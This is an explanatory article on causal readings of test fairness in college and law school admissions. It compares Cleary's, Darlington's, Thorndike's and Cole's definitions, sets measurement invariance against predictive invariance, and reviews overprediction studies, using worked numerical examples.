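# Causal Interpretations of Test Fairness: Ability, Later Grades and What Test Scores Can Show

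## Tests, later grades and what a causal claim about a score would say

Colleges, law schools and employers use standardised tests to choose among more applicants than they can take. The best-known in the United States are the SAT, for college admission, and the LSAT, for law school. The institution sees an applicant's score before it decides and the outcome only later, usually as a grade point average (GPA), the mean of a student's course grades. When two groups of applicants have different average scores, people ask whether the test is fair. Since the 1960s, researchers have mostly answered by comparing the scores with later grades.

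That comparison is statistical, but its readers often draw causal conclusions from it, such as that the test holds one group back or that a gap in scores comes from a gap in ability. Four variables help show what such conclusions would require. Group (A) is the social category being compared, such as race or sex. R is the test score. The criterion (Y) is the later outcome that the test is supposed to predict, here GPA. These three letters follow *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a history that compares the testing literature with recent work in machine learning. The fourth variable is ability (θ, or theta), which nobody observes directly. It is the skill or knowledge that the test's makers want to measure, as it stands on the day of the test.

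Ability in this sense is developed rather than inborn. Anne Anastasi, a psychologist at Fordham University, traced the idea of inborn ability in *Aptitude and Achievement Tests* (1984) to the early days of testing, when many psychologists supposed that aptitude tests measured innate capacity and achievement tests measured learning. One product of this idea was the "achievement quotient" of the 1920s, which divided a pupil's educational age by his or her mental age, with 100 standing for performance exactly at capacity. Some pupils scored above 100, which would mean they had exceeded their own capacity. Anastasi held that both kinds of test measure "developed abilities", and the College Board had by then come to describe the SAT in the same terms. Schooling can therefore raise θ, and two groups may differ in θ for any number of reasons.

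### A small example

Suppose that eight people apply to a college, which admits them all.

| Group (A) | Test score (R) | GPA (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 600 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 600 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 700 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 500 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 600 | 3.0 |

Group 1 averages 600 on the test and group 0 averages 500, a gap of 100 points. Average GPAs are 3.0 and 2.5.

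Regression finds the straight line that predicts one variable from another with the smallest sum of squared errors. For these eight students, predicted GPA equals the score divided by 200, so a student who scores 500 has a predicted GPA of 2.5. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The correlation is 0.90 between score and GPA, 0.58 between group and score, and 0.52 between group and GPA.

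A partial correlation is the correlation left between two variables once a third has been held constant statistically. To compute it, an analyst predicts each of the two from the third by regression, and then correlates the errors. For group and score, with GPA held constant, this amounts to

ρ(AR·Y) = (ρ(AR) − ρ(AY) × ρ(RY)) / √[(1 − ρ(AY)²)(1 − ρ(RY)²)],

where ρ stands for a correlation. The result here is 0.30: after allowing for GPA, members of group 1 still tend to have the higher scores. Hold the score constant instead, and the partial correlation between group and GPA is exactly zero, because the same line fits both groups. So the same eight rows show a link with group or no link, depending on which variable the analyst holds constant. Neither figure is yet a finding about causes.

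### Arrows among the four variables

A causal graph states the causal assumptions openly. Each arrow in it means that one variable directly affects another. A simple graph for testing has three arrows:

A → θ, θ → R, θ → Y.

Group affects ability (through schooling, for instance), and ability affects both the score and the grades. Two other arrows are disputed. A → R would mean that something about group membership changes scores among people of equal ability, and A → Y would mean the same for grades.

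An arrow in a causal graph is a claim about what would happen under an intervention. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, a 2024 paper, defines an intervention as fixing a variable to a specific state, which differs from observing it in that state. Fixing R at 600 is usually written do(R = 600). One variable has a causal effect on another if fixing the first changes the distribution of the second.

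For the eight applicants, a college that sees a 600 instead of a 500 should raise its forecast of the student's GPA by half a point. But if a clerk mistypes a 500 as a 600, the clerk has intervened on R, and under the three-arrow graph the student's grades will not change, because no arrow runs from R to Y. (In life, a score can affect grades by getting a student into a different college, but the graph leaves this out.) The regression line is therefore useful for forecasting grades but would badly mislead anyone who hoped to raise them by raising scores.

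In this graph, θ is a confounder of score and grades, a common cause that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. As *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, a confounder makes it hard to tell whether a dependence between two variables is causal. The variable θ is also a mediator between group and score, meaning that group affects score through it.

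The arrows that leave A are harder to interpret, since nobody can assign an applicant to another race or sex. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, review the two main positions. The first follows the statistician Paul Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation". On this view, race and gender are not causes at all, though particular things that go with them may be. The second, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, allows hypothetical interventions that no human could carry out, much as physicists speak of the moon's effect on the tides. Suk and Lyu take the first position because they want causes that a test developer can act on. They would ask how a girl would have done with the exposure to sports that is typical of boys, rather than how she would have done had she been a boy. That narrower reading is enough for the arrows here, although counterfactual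 fairness, a later criterion from machine learning, does depend on what a prediction would have been had the person belonged to another group.

### Three questions about one gap

The question *What caused the gap in scores?* covers every path from A to R and the history that produced those paths. Answering it requires evidence from outside the test: records of what the applicants had learned and where, and preferably an intervention, such as changing the schooling of some pupils but not others and then measuring the gap again. In 1961 Anastasi called "the confusion of measurement with etiology" (etiology meaning causal origin) a common misuse of tests, and warned that no score, "however derived", can "reveal the origin of the behavior it reflects". She reasoned that if surroundings influence behaviour, they will also influence the sample of behaviour that a test collects. A perfectly accurate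 test can therefore show a gap that has an unjust origin. In a later article, *Some Emerging Trends in Psychological Measurement*, she distinguished the backward reference of scores, to the experience that explains them, from their forward reference, to what a person is ready to do next.

*Does the test add a gap that ability does not account for?* If so, there is a direct arrow A → R, which means measurement bias. Suk and Lyu discuss a mathematics question about basketball from the SAT of the 1980s, which about 27% more boys than girls answered correctly. That figure compares all boys with all girls, so it mixes any difference in mathematical ability with any advantage from knowing basketball. Checking for bias requires comparing boys and girls of equal ability. Psychometricians call a difference that remains in this comparison differential item functioning.

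Matching test takers on ability is difficult because ability cannot be observed directly. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that answers alone cannot separate a difference in ability from a difference in how the questions work. In their five-question example, three questions work identically in two groups, while the fourth and fifth favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds, a scale for the chance of a right answer. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth question is fair and uses it to put the groups on a common scale, the favoured group's average ability appears 0.8 higher than it is. The three fair questions then appear biased against that group by 0.8, and the fourth appears biased against it by 0.2. This description fits the answers as well as the correct one does, and a larger sample would not distinguish them.

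Comparing questions can show that two of them behave differently, but not which one is at fault. To decide that, the analyst needs an anchor, a question that there is independent reason to think fair. The analyst could instead assume that most questions are fair, which gives the correct result in this example but is still an assumption. If every question favoured one group by the same amount, the comparison would find nothing. Wallin and Huang's algebra implies that such a test would produce the same answers as a fair test taken by groups that differ in ability. Investigating measurement bias therefore requires knowledge of the questions' content, or a second measure of ability that does not share the first one's faults. Testers have often used later grades as that second measure.

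The three-arrow graph assumed that ability causes both the score and the later grades. The correlation of 0.90 between score and GPA in the eight-applicant example is consistent with this, and group cannot be the correlation's only source, since score and GPA also correlate at 0.86 within each group. But other common causes would produce the same pattern. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 13*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that prediction from a test runs "not from cause to effect, but from one effect to another". The graph also treats score and grades as effects of a common cause, but Skinner located the common causes in a person's history and present surroundings, with no inner ability in between.

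Evidence on this question would require changing ability and measuring both scores and later grades. If a college taught algebra to a random half of its applicants, and their scores and later grades both rose, that would support both arrows out of θ. If it taught them only how to guess well on multiple-choice questions, and scores rose while grades did not, R would have changed without a change in θ. A correlation between scores and grades, however high, cannot replace either experiment.

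Each of the three answers can change without changing the others. Suppose that the schools most members of group 0 attended taught less algebra. An algebra test may still measure everyone correctly, and the same algebra may help everyone in college courses, even if the schools caused the entire gap. Someone who calls the test unfair because the schools are unequal is answering the first question, while someone who calls it fair because it measures algebra accurately is answering the second. They could both be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the test is fair.

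### Fairness as prediction

One response was to set aside the question of causes. Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, quoted Anastasi's warning in support of this. He limited the inquiry to the use of a test to predict a specific criterion, and complained that questions of etiology sometimes "clouded" discussions of fairness in prediction. He acknowledged that prediction was only one of many uses of tests, but it is the one that matters for selection. This approach is useful because a college can compare forecasts with grades without settling why its applicants differ, though the comparison does not explain those differences.

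The idea was older than Linn's article. Turnbull (1951), in *Socio-Economic Status and Predictive Test Scores*, a memorandum for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), concluded that fairness, like validity, lies "in the relation of test scores to criteria" and not in the tests or the scores themselves. On this view, the same test can be fair for predicting college grades and unfair for predicting job success. Turnbull named the criterion first, then judged equal or unequal scores between groups by their effect on prediction.

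Turnbull left open why "unfavored groups" had a low average, allowing that the fault might be "of society or of biology". He was less careful about whether the tests measure ability fairly. He concluded that intelligence tests appraise the ability of those groups as fairly as anyone else's, for the purpose of predicting success "in schools as now organized". His evidence was about prediction, but he worded part of this conclusion as though it were about measurement. The difference matters because, if some advantage unrelated to ability raises both grades and test scores, the scores will predict grades very well and still be poor measures of ability.

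Most later work starts from the definition given by T. Anne Cleary, also of ETS. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1968) called a test biased for members of a subgroup if, when it predicts a criterion for which it was designed, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". That is, the common regression line's predictions for them are "consistently too high or too low". Cleary added that the word "bias" may suggest unfairness, particularly where the prediction is too low. Cleary's 1966 ETS report had used nearly the same wording.

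Cleary's definition concerns errors that persist across a group, since individual predictions usually miss. In the table above, two students in each group miss their predicted GPA by 0.3, one above it and one below, and the errors average zero in both groups. The test is therefore unbiased by this definition, despite the 100-point gap. If every GPA in group 0 were 0.4 lower, a new line fitted to all eight students would predict GPAs that are too high for group 0 and too low for group 1, and the test would be biased.

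This is now called predictive bias, a systematic difference between groups in the criterion among people with the same test score. Anyone with records of A, R and Y can look for it, which explains much of the definition's appeal. The calculation doesn't include ability or any causal arrows. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington set out a rival definition, and the case for it rested on how ability affects scores.

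## Darlington's causal definition of a fair test and the objection that grades are not ability

Darlington's article, *Another Look at "Cultural Fairness"* (1971), put Cleary's definition and three alternatives into one mathematical form so that readers could compare them. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, each definition specifies ρ(AR), the correlation between group and score that a fair test would show. In three of the four, ρ(AR) depends on ρ(AY), the correlation between group and criterion, and in two of those it also depends on ρ(RY), the correlation between score and criterion. Darlington graphed the definitions with ρ(AY) fixed at 0.2. The table uses that value and a ρ(RY) of 0.5.

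| Darlington's definitions | ρ(AR) of a fair test | Value here | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cleary's | ρ(AY) / ρ(RY) | 0.4 | 80 points |
| 2. Thorndike's | ρ(AY) | 0.2 | 40 points |
| 3. The product definition | ρ(AY) × ρ(RY) | 0.1 | 20 points |
| 4. The zero-correlation definition | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

The last column assumes two groups of equal size and a test whose scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of 100 points. With equal groups, the gap between their average scores, in standard deviations, is twice the correlation between test score and group. So for the same students and grades, a fair test might put the groups' averages 80 points apart or give them the same average, depending on the definition of fairness.

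Cleary's requirement that a test make no consistent errors of prediction becomes, here, a requirement that group membership and the criterion be uncorrelated when the test score is held constant.

The psychologist Robert Thorndike, also in 1971, wanted colleges and employers to select from each group in proportion to the share of its members who would succeed. Nancy Cole illustrated this in *Bias in Selection* (1972), a report for the American College Testing Program. If 50% of one group and 80% of another are successful, the proportions selected from the two groups should also be in the ratio 50 to 80. In terms of correlations, the groups should be as far apart on the test as on the criterion.

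Darlington briefly introduced the "starkly simple" zero-correlation definition, which makes sense if the groups have the same distribution of ability. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* calls that assumption "unlikely" when discussing single test questions. Still, the United States Employment Service adopted something close to this definition in 1981, when it began to give each job applicant a percentile rank within his or her own ethnic group. This "race-norming" necessarily removed average differences between groups. It drew heated debate, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it.

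The definitions diverge further when the test is a worse predictor. If ρ(RY) falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the fair gap doubles to 160 points under Cleary's definition but halves to 10 under the product definition. If ρ(RY) falls below 0.2, Cleary's formula requires a correlation above 1, which no test can have. Cleary's, Thorndike's and the product definition converge as ρ(RY) approaches 1. Darlington proved that at any lower value, Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are incompatible unless group and criterion are uncorrelated.

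Thorndike's figure is always the geometric mean of the figures from Cleary's definition and the product definition. For example, 0.2 is the square root of 0.4 × 0.1. Darlington called Thorndike's definition a compromise and doubted that it would settle anything, because psychometricians rarely agree on definitions by compromising.

In the earlier example of eight applicants, ρ(AR) was 0.58. Given their grades, a fair test would need a ρ(AR) of 0.58 under Cleary's definition, 0.52 under Thorndike's, 0.47 under the product definition and zero under the last definition. The test is therefore fair by Cleary's definition and unfair by the other three.

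### Why group should not matter once ability is constant

The product definition comes from the partial correlation between group and score with the criterion held constant. The formula for it has ρ(AR) − ρ(AY) × ρ(RY) on top, and a fraction is zero when its numerator is zero. A partial correlation of zero therefore means that

ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) × ρ(RY).

Cleary's definition comes from the same formula with R and Y swapped. The numerator is then ρ(AY) − ρ(AR) × ρ(RY), and setting it to zero gives ρ(AR) = ρ(AY) / ρ(RY). An analyst checks Cleary's definition by comparing the grades of students who had the same score, and checks the product definition by comparing the scores of students who earned the same grades.

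The algebra shows that Cleary's definition makes the errors in estimating Y from R uncorrelated with group, while the product definition does this for the errors in estimating R from Y. With the figures in the table, the covariance between group and the errors in estimating Y from R (in standardised units) is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0 for Cleary's definition and 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 for the product definition. Hutchinson and Mitchell instead write that only the product definition has the first property, and they credit the proof to Darlington.

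Darlington compared scores among people with the same criterion value, although an admissions office needs to predict the criterion from the score. His reason was that the ability a test is meant to measure causally affects how a person performs on it. If group affects the score only through ability, as in the graph A → θ → R, then people of equal ability should have the same average score whatever their group. Any correlation between group and score among people of equal ability would be a sign of measurement bias.

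This is a good argument if the criterion is ability. An analyst who had data on θ, group and score could use one partial correlation to learn whether the test adds its own gap between groups, at least where the relations are linear. The product definition would then be close to a definition of measurement bias, and would describe a fair *test* much better than Cleary's definition, which concerns forecasts.

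### A grade cannot cause an earlier score

John Hunter and Frank Schmidt objected in *Critical Analysis of the Statistical and Ethical Implications of Various Definitions of Test Bias* (1976) that testers do not have a measure of ability itself. In Hutchinson and Mitchell's summary, testers typically have only a proxy for ability, such as GPA four years later, and it is wrong to treat that GPA as a cause of the entrance examination score.

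Darlington's argument depends on students' ability on the day of the test, because only their ability at that time can affect their answers. The college's records instead contain grades earned in later years, so when the analyst computes the partial correlation, Y is GPA. The formula stays the same, but the premise behind it changes from "ability affects the test score", which is plausible, to "grades affect the test score", which is false because students earned the grades after taking the test.

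Without that premise, there is no reason to expect a zero. In the three-arrow graph, ability lies on the path from group to score, while grades sit at the end of a separate arrow. Holding ability constant blocks the path, but holding grades constant blocks it only to the extent that grades reveal ability.

Hunter and Schmidt concluded more broadly that a purely statistical definition of fairness hides the causal assumptions it depends on. The product definition, for example, has the same formula whether Y is college GPA, a second test taken the same morning, or the price of the family's house. A zero partial correlation would mean something different in each case, and readers cannot tell from the formula alone which meaning applies.

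Hunter and Schmidt also held that the choice among definitions depends on ethics, and they could not agree on a definition themselves. They described three positions that cannot be reconciled. An *unqualified individualist* wants to select the people with the highest predicted performance and would use any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex. A *qualified individualist* also wants the best prediction but refuses to use group membership, even where it would help. A supporter of *quotas* holds that each group is entitled to a share of the places.

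Darlington might not have minded this part of the criticism, because his own proposal did not rest on the causal case he put forward for the product definition. According to Cole, he rejected all four of his definitions and proposed that institutions state openly how much they value selecting members of a particular group. The institution chooses a number k and treats a criterion score of Y from a minority applicant as worth the same as a score of Y + k from a majority applicant. If k is 0.2 grade points, a minority applicant with a predicted GPA of 2.8 ranks level with a majority applicant at 3.0. If k is zero, the institution simply selects by predicted grades. Darlington called a test culturally *optimal* if it best serves the stated preference, which is a policy judgement and needs no theory of what causes scores.

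### An unbiased test that fails the product definition

A model with known causes shows how much damage the switch from ability to grades can do. Suppose that ability alone drives both scores and grades:

θ = 0.4A + noise

R = 0.8θ + noise

Y = 0.6θ + noise

All four variables are in standard-deviation units, and the three noise terms are independent of group and of one another. No arrow runs directly from group to the score, so the test has no measurement bias. The groups differ in ability, for whatever reason.

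When a single path of arrows joins two variables in a linear model like this, or when they share a single common cause, their correlation is the product of the coefficients along the way:

ρ(AR) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

ρ(AY) = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

ρ(RY) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Hold ability constant, and the numerator of the partial correlation between group and score is 0.32 − 0.4 × 0.8, which is zero, as Darlington's argument predicts. Hold grades constant instead, and the result is

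ρ(AR·Y) = (0.32 − 0.24 × 0.48) / √[(1 − 0.24²)(1 − 0.48²)] = 0.2048 / 0.8516 ≈ 0.24.

(This matches ρ(AY) to two decimals by coincidence.) The product definition would require ρ(AR) to be 0.12 rather than 0.32, so an analyst who applied it to these records would call an unbiased test biased.

If the two groups are the same size and test scores have a standard deviation of 100, group 1 averages 64 points more than group 0. Among students with the same GPA, the gap is still 43 points, because students with equal grades do not have equal ability. GPA in this model is largely noise, and group 0 has the lower average ability, so a student from group 0 with a high GPA is more likely to have been lucky than a student from group 1 with the same GPA. Among students with the same GPA, the groups still differ in ability by about 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 overall, and the test measures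 that difference correctly.

A biased test can also satisfy the product definition. If someone subtracts 43 points from the score of every member of group 1 on the same test, equally able people get unequal scores, which is a crude form of measurement bias. Yet the partial correlation given grades is then zero, so the test satisfies the definition. A tester who used later grades to find and remove bias could therefore introduce it.

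The unbiased test would also fail the other three definitions. Thorndike's requires a correlation of 0.24 here. Cleary's requires 0.50, so one regression line for both groups would mispredict grades. Any test that satisfies these equations will fail the product definition if the groups differ in ability and grades measure ability imperfectly.

### Grades as a substitute for earlier ability

A defender of Darlington can concede that grades do not cause scores and reply that the argument does not require them to. An analyst holds GPA constant because it indicates how able the student was at admission. If ability is fairly stable, a later measure of it may be nearly as good as an earlier one, just as a person's height at 22 is a good guide to their height at 18. The timing of grades would then not be a problem, but it would still matter how accurately they measure ability at admission.

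This seems right as long as group has no separate influence on later ability or grades. Suppose that ability at admission correlates at 0.75 with ability during college, and that ability during college correlates at 0.8 with GPA. Then ρ(θY) is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the same as in the worked example, and four years of change act like ordinary measurement error. But if the change differed by group, for instance because one group got better teaching at college, group would affect grades by a path that bypasses earlier ability, and the error in GPA would be more than random noise.

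The standard remedy for measurement error is correction for attenuation, which estimates what a correlation would have been with perfect measures. In the worked example, dividing ρ(AY) and ρ(RY) by 0.6 recovers ability's true correlations with group (0.4) and score (0.8), and 0.32 − 0.4 × 0.8 is zero.

The analyst needs to know the 0.6, however, and the records do not contain it. They supply three correlations. The model has three coefficients, and a possible direct effect of group on the score makes a fourth unknown. Here is what the same records imply under three assumptions about how closely grades follow ability:

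| Assumed ρ(θY) | Implied ρ(Aθ) | Implied ρ(θR) | Implied partial correlation of group and score, given ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 | −0.57 |

The first row describes a test biased in favour of group 1, and the last describes one strongly biased against it. All three rows fit the observed correlations exactly. Lord (1972), in *Significance Test for a Partial Correlation Corrected for Attenuation*, warned more generally that an analyst cannot safely infer even the sign of the partial correlation between true scores from the partial correlation between fallible scores. Lord added that the corrected figure will sometimes have an "overwhelming sampling error", and devised a significance test for cases in which knowing the sign is enough. The significance test helps with small samples, but it cannot supply the value of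 ρ(θY) when that is unknown.

The correction requires knowing how closely grades track θ, the ability that the test measures, and the usual evidence of reliability does not show this either. Grades from one year could agree closely with grades from the next because they reflect steady work habits as well as θ. A college therefore cannot conclude from this agreement that GPA contains little error as a measure of θ.

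A different proxy for ability can avoid both the delay and the college. *Identifying test items that perform differentially in population subgroups* applied the same partial correlation to individual verbal questions on the GRE Aptitude Test, an American examination for graduate study. It correlated answers with race or sex while holding the total score constant. The results agreed with those of a method based on item characteristic curves (which plot the chance of a correct answer against ability) on the proportion of questions that worked differently between groups. The total score comes from the same sitting as the answers, so there is no delay. But it is still a fallible measure, and it includes any advantage that one group has on every question.

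So the reply makes Hunter and Schmidt's objection easier to address, by turning it into a question about the size and kind of error in grades as a proxy for ability, but does not remove it. An analyst with good independent evidence about ρ(θY), and reason to think that group membership has no separate effect on grades, could use a corrected version of the product definition to look for measurement bias. The uncorrected version, applied to GPA, is not informative about measurement bias.

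### Equal chances for those who would succeed

Cole reached the product definition by different reasoning. She was dissatisfied with selection by predicted grades because it leads to a relatively high cutoff for a group for which the test predicts poorly, so the test's inaccuracy puts that group's members at a disadvantage. Cole thought that an applicant who would succeed if selected "deserves a guarantee of fairness in selection".

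Her *equal opportunity model* sets a pass mark on the criterion, Y*, and a cutoff on the test for each group, r₁ and r₀. Selection is fair when

P(R > r₁ | Y > Y*, A = 1) = P(R > r₀ | Y > Y*, A = 0).

The left side is the chance that a member of group 1 who would succeed is selected, and the right side is the corresponding chance for group 0. If that chance is 80% in one group, it must also be 80% in the other. Cole observed in a footnote that this model satisfies Darlington's product definition and so gives that definition "an entirely different rationale".

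Cole's rationale makes no claim about what causes test scores. Cole groups applicants by how they would turn out and asks whether the selection procedure gave them equal chances, so Hunter and Schmidt's objection that grades come later does not apply. The rationale still relies on a hypothetical, because a college never sees whether the applicants it turns away "would succeed if selected". But that hypothetical is a claim about the effect of admission on grades, not about ability and scores.

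Cole did not prove that her principle matches Darlington's formula, and the match is only approximate. Consider an example with the values from the first table and ρ(AR) at the 0.1 that the product definition requires. The two groups are equal in size, and scores and grades are normally distributed within each. The pass mark is the average GPA, and the single cutoff is the average score. About 68% of the potentially successful members of group 1 are then selected, compared with about 65% in group 0. The percentages differ because Cole treats everyone above the pass mark alike, and the successful members of group 1 are on average further above it. If her principle instead required equal chances for people who would earn the *same* GPA, it would lead exactly to the product definition in this linear model.

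Machine learning has names for both versions. Cole's requirement is what Moritz Hardt and colleagues called equality of opportunity in 2016. It says that among people with the good outcome, every group should have the same chance of a favourable decision. The stricter version is *separation*, which requires the score to be independent of group among people with the same outcome. Hutchinson and Mitchell match the product definition with separation, Cleary's with *sufficiency* (the outcome is independent of group among people with the same score), and the zero-correlation definition with demographic parity. In one sentence they pair Thorndike's definition with independence of group and score, but their summary table gives it no counterpart. The table must be right, because Thorndike's definition allows a correlation of 0.2 in the example above.

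These pairs coincide only under special distributions. Hutchinson and Mitchell name the multivariate normal, in which every variable and every weighted sum of the variables follows a bell curve. A variable with two values can't be normal, so their condition never strictly holds when race or sex is recorded as one of two groups. A weaker condition is enough for separation, namely that the score equals a straight-line function of the criterion and group, plus noise with the same distribution for everyone.

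Without some such condition, a zero correlation can hide a large difference. For example, three applicants from group 1 might score 400, 500 and 600, while three from group 0 all score 500. The averages are equal, so group has no correlation with score, but a college with a cutoff of 550 would admit only from group 1. A correlation can also appear when group makes no difference to scores at any given GPA. If scores rise with grades along a curve and an analyst fits a straight line, the errors may correlate with group.

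Cole's argument defends the formula for a different purpose. Darlington's causal argument was about the test itself, and the test's makers could have used it to decide whether to repair the test. Cole's is about how the test is used, which a college can change directly by choosing different cutoffs. In the worked example, where the test is unbiased, a college could give applicants who would earn the same GPA the same chance of admission by setting the cutoff 43 points lower for group 0. Whether it should do so depends on what applicants are owed, and an unqualified individualist and a supporter of quotas would disagree about that. American employers no longer have the choice, because the 1991 Act that ended race-norming also forbids them to use different cutoffs by race or sex.

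## Why a test that measures ability equally well can still mispredict grades

A test has *measurement invariance* if people of the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group:

P(R | θ, A) = P(R | θ).

It has *predictive invariance* if people with the same score go on to have the same distribution of grades, whatever their group:

P(Y | R, A) = P(Y | R).

A test has measurement bias if it lacks measurement invariance, and predictive bias if it lacks predictive invariance. Cleary's definition is slightly weaker than predictive invariance because it compares only average grades at each score.

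Researchers have often treated the two conditions as one. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008), Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts complained that psychologists kept citing equal regression lines as evidence that a test measures equally well in every group. They suggested that the confusion comes from treating the criterion (here, grades) as the ability itself, and from assuming that equal regressions of grades on scores imply equal regressions of scores on grades.

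In the linear example from the discussion of Darlington, ability alone drives scores and grades, so the test has measurement invariance, but it still mispredicts grades. The groups' average abilities differ by 0.8 standard deviations. Within each group, a student who scores one standard deviation higher earns grades that are 0.45 standard deviations higher on average. The groups are 0.64 apart on the test, so their scores account for a gap in grades of 0.45 × 0.64 ≈ 0.29. The actual gap is 0.48, and the remaining 0.19 is the average difference in later grades between members of the two groups with the same score.

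If GPA has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a gap of 0.19 standard deviations is about 0.13 of a grade point. A college that fits one regression line to everyone will predict grades for group 0 that are too high by 0.09 standard deviations on average, an error called overprediction, and grades for group 1 that are too low by the same amount. If the college fitted its line to group 1 alone, it would overpredict group 0's grades by the full 0.19 standard deviations.

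This test is therefore biased in favour of group 0 by Cleary's definition, although it looked biased against group 0 by 43 points under the product definition applied to grades.

A test can also have predictive invariance without measurement invariance. Suppose someone subtracts 43 points from the score of every member of group 0. (This number is close to the earlier one by coincidence.) A single regression line now fits both groups and the overprediction disappears, but members of group 0 score 43 points lower than equally able members of group 1.

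### Error in the scores

Overprediction arises in this example because scores contain error. If the test has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, group 1 averages 532 and group 0 averages 468. If one student from each group scores 600, the student from group 0 is further above their group's average, so a larger part of their score is likely to be luck, as with a high GPA.

The psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula for this in 1927:

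expected true score = group average + r × (score − group average).

Here r is the test's reliability within the group, the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability rather than error. In the example r is about 0.60, so the expected true score is 532 + 0.60 × 68 ≈ 573 for the student from group 1 and 468 + 0.60 × 132 ≈ 547 for the student from group 0. Grades depend on ability, so the student from group 1 can expect better grades.

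This effect does not depend on college. If both students took another version of the same test that afternoon, their expected scores would again be 573 and 547. In *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies*, Reilly (1973) made the general point that, under certain conditions, the two groups' regression lines should have equal slopes and unequal intercepts even when the test and the criterion are parallel forms. A test can therefore fail Cleary's definition even when it is used to predict scores on another version of itself.

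The gap in grades at the same score equals the effect of ability on grades, times (1 − r), times the gap in ability. In the example that is 0.6 × 0.40 × 0.8 ≈ 0.19. The effect shrinks as the test becomes more accurate:

| Share of all variation in scores that comes from ability | Gap in later grades at the same score |
|---|---|
| 0.64 (the example) | 0.19 standard deviations |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 |
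| 1.00 | 0 |

The gap also disappears if the groups have the same distribution of ability. Otherwise, apart from what Borsboom and colleagues call "some esoteric situations", a test that has one kind of invariance must lack the other. They credit this general result to the psychometrician Roger Millsap, who proved it in 1997 for the common factor model, in which one unobserved variable accounts for the correlations among the measures. In the linear example, an exception would arise if teachers gave members of group 0 grades 0.19 standard deviations higher than those of equally able members of group 1. The two effects would then cancel, and the test would have both kinds of invariance.

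### Predictors left out of the equation

Grades also depend on things the test does not measure. Suppose that a one-standard-deviation improvement in study habits raises GPA by 0.3 standard deviations, and that among equally able students, group 1 averages half a standard deviation higher in study habits. Even a test with no error would then leave an average GPA gap of 0.15 standard deviations between students from the two groups with the same score. If group 0 had the better habits, the gap would be reversed and the common line would underpredict group 0's grades. Adding a measure of study habits to the regression would remove this part of the gap to the extent that the measure was accurate.

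Robert Linn and Charles Werts raised both problems, unreliable scores and omitted predictors, in a 1971 article on how to study test bias. *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement* (Linn and Werts, 1971), a bulletin from the same year, gave a warning much like Lord's about ignoring measurement error in partial correlations and also applied it to analysis of covariance. Overprediction on its own is therefore weak evidence about a test. Interpreting it requires knowing how much error the scores contain and what else affects the grades.

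### What studies of prediction have found

Cleary had trouble finding integrated colleges with enough Black students for the 1966 study, and administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many they had. At one eastern college with about 5,000 male students, two people independently classified students by race from identification photographs. A third person settled disagreements, and a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, served as a check. Cleary compared the Black students with white students matched on curriculum and year, and with a random sample of white students.

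At the two eastern colleges in the study, Cleary found no significant differences between the regression lines. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed, and the test overpredicted Black students' grades. Cleary concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students at one of the three colleges, and declined to generalise because the three did not represent the full range of colleges in the United States. The study could also have missed a real difference at the eastern colleges. The second had 148 Black students, and a comparison of that many with an equal number of white students would detect a gap of 0.19 standard deviations less than half the time.

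Later studies mostly found overprediction too. The largest, by Krista Mattern and Brian Patterson of the College Board, found consistent overprediction for Black students in the records of more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008.

Linn and Hastings (1984), in *Group differentiated prediction*, looked for the causes of overprediction in data on Black and white students at 30 law schools. Overprediction was smaller at schools where the regression predicted white students' grades more accurately, as one would expect if error and missing predictors produce the effect. They also showed that overprediction can occur when schools select students on things the regression leaves out. Suppose a school reads recommendation letters, and white applicants with low scores need stronger letters to get in than Black applicants with the same scores. Among admitted students with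 the same low score, white students will then have better letters, and probably better grades, even if letters and grades are related in the same way in both groups.

To correct for this, Linn and Hastings used a procedure devised by the economist James Heckman, which estimates each person's chance of selection and adjusts the regression for it. The correction essentially eliminated the overprediction. But errors in the scores should cause some overprediction by themselves if the groups differ in ability, so either the correction also removed some of that effect or something else offset it. Heckman's procedure also relies on hard-to-check assumptions about the unrecorded reasons for admission.

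### Doubts about the standard method

Two groups' regression lines can differ in intercept, meaning that one line is higher than the other, or in slope, meaning that performance rises faster with scores in one group. By 2010 most industrial psychologists agreed that slopes rarely differ, and that when intercepts differ, using a single line for both groups usually favours minority applicants. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (2010), argued that the standard method would tend to produce both findings whether or not they were true.

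Researchers simulated about 16 billion samples under 3,185,000 combinations of conditions, varying factors such as the true bias, the sample size, the reliability of the measures and the gap in average scores. Because they had set the bias themselves, they could check whether the usual regression tests detected it. These tests were likely to miss differences in slope and to report differences in intercept that did not exist in the simulated population.

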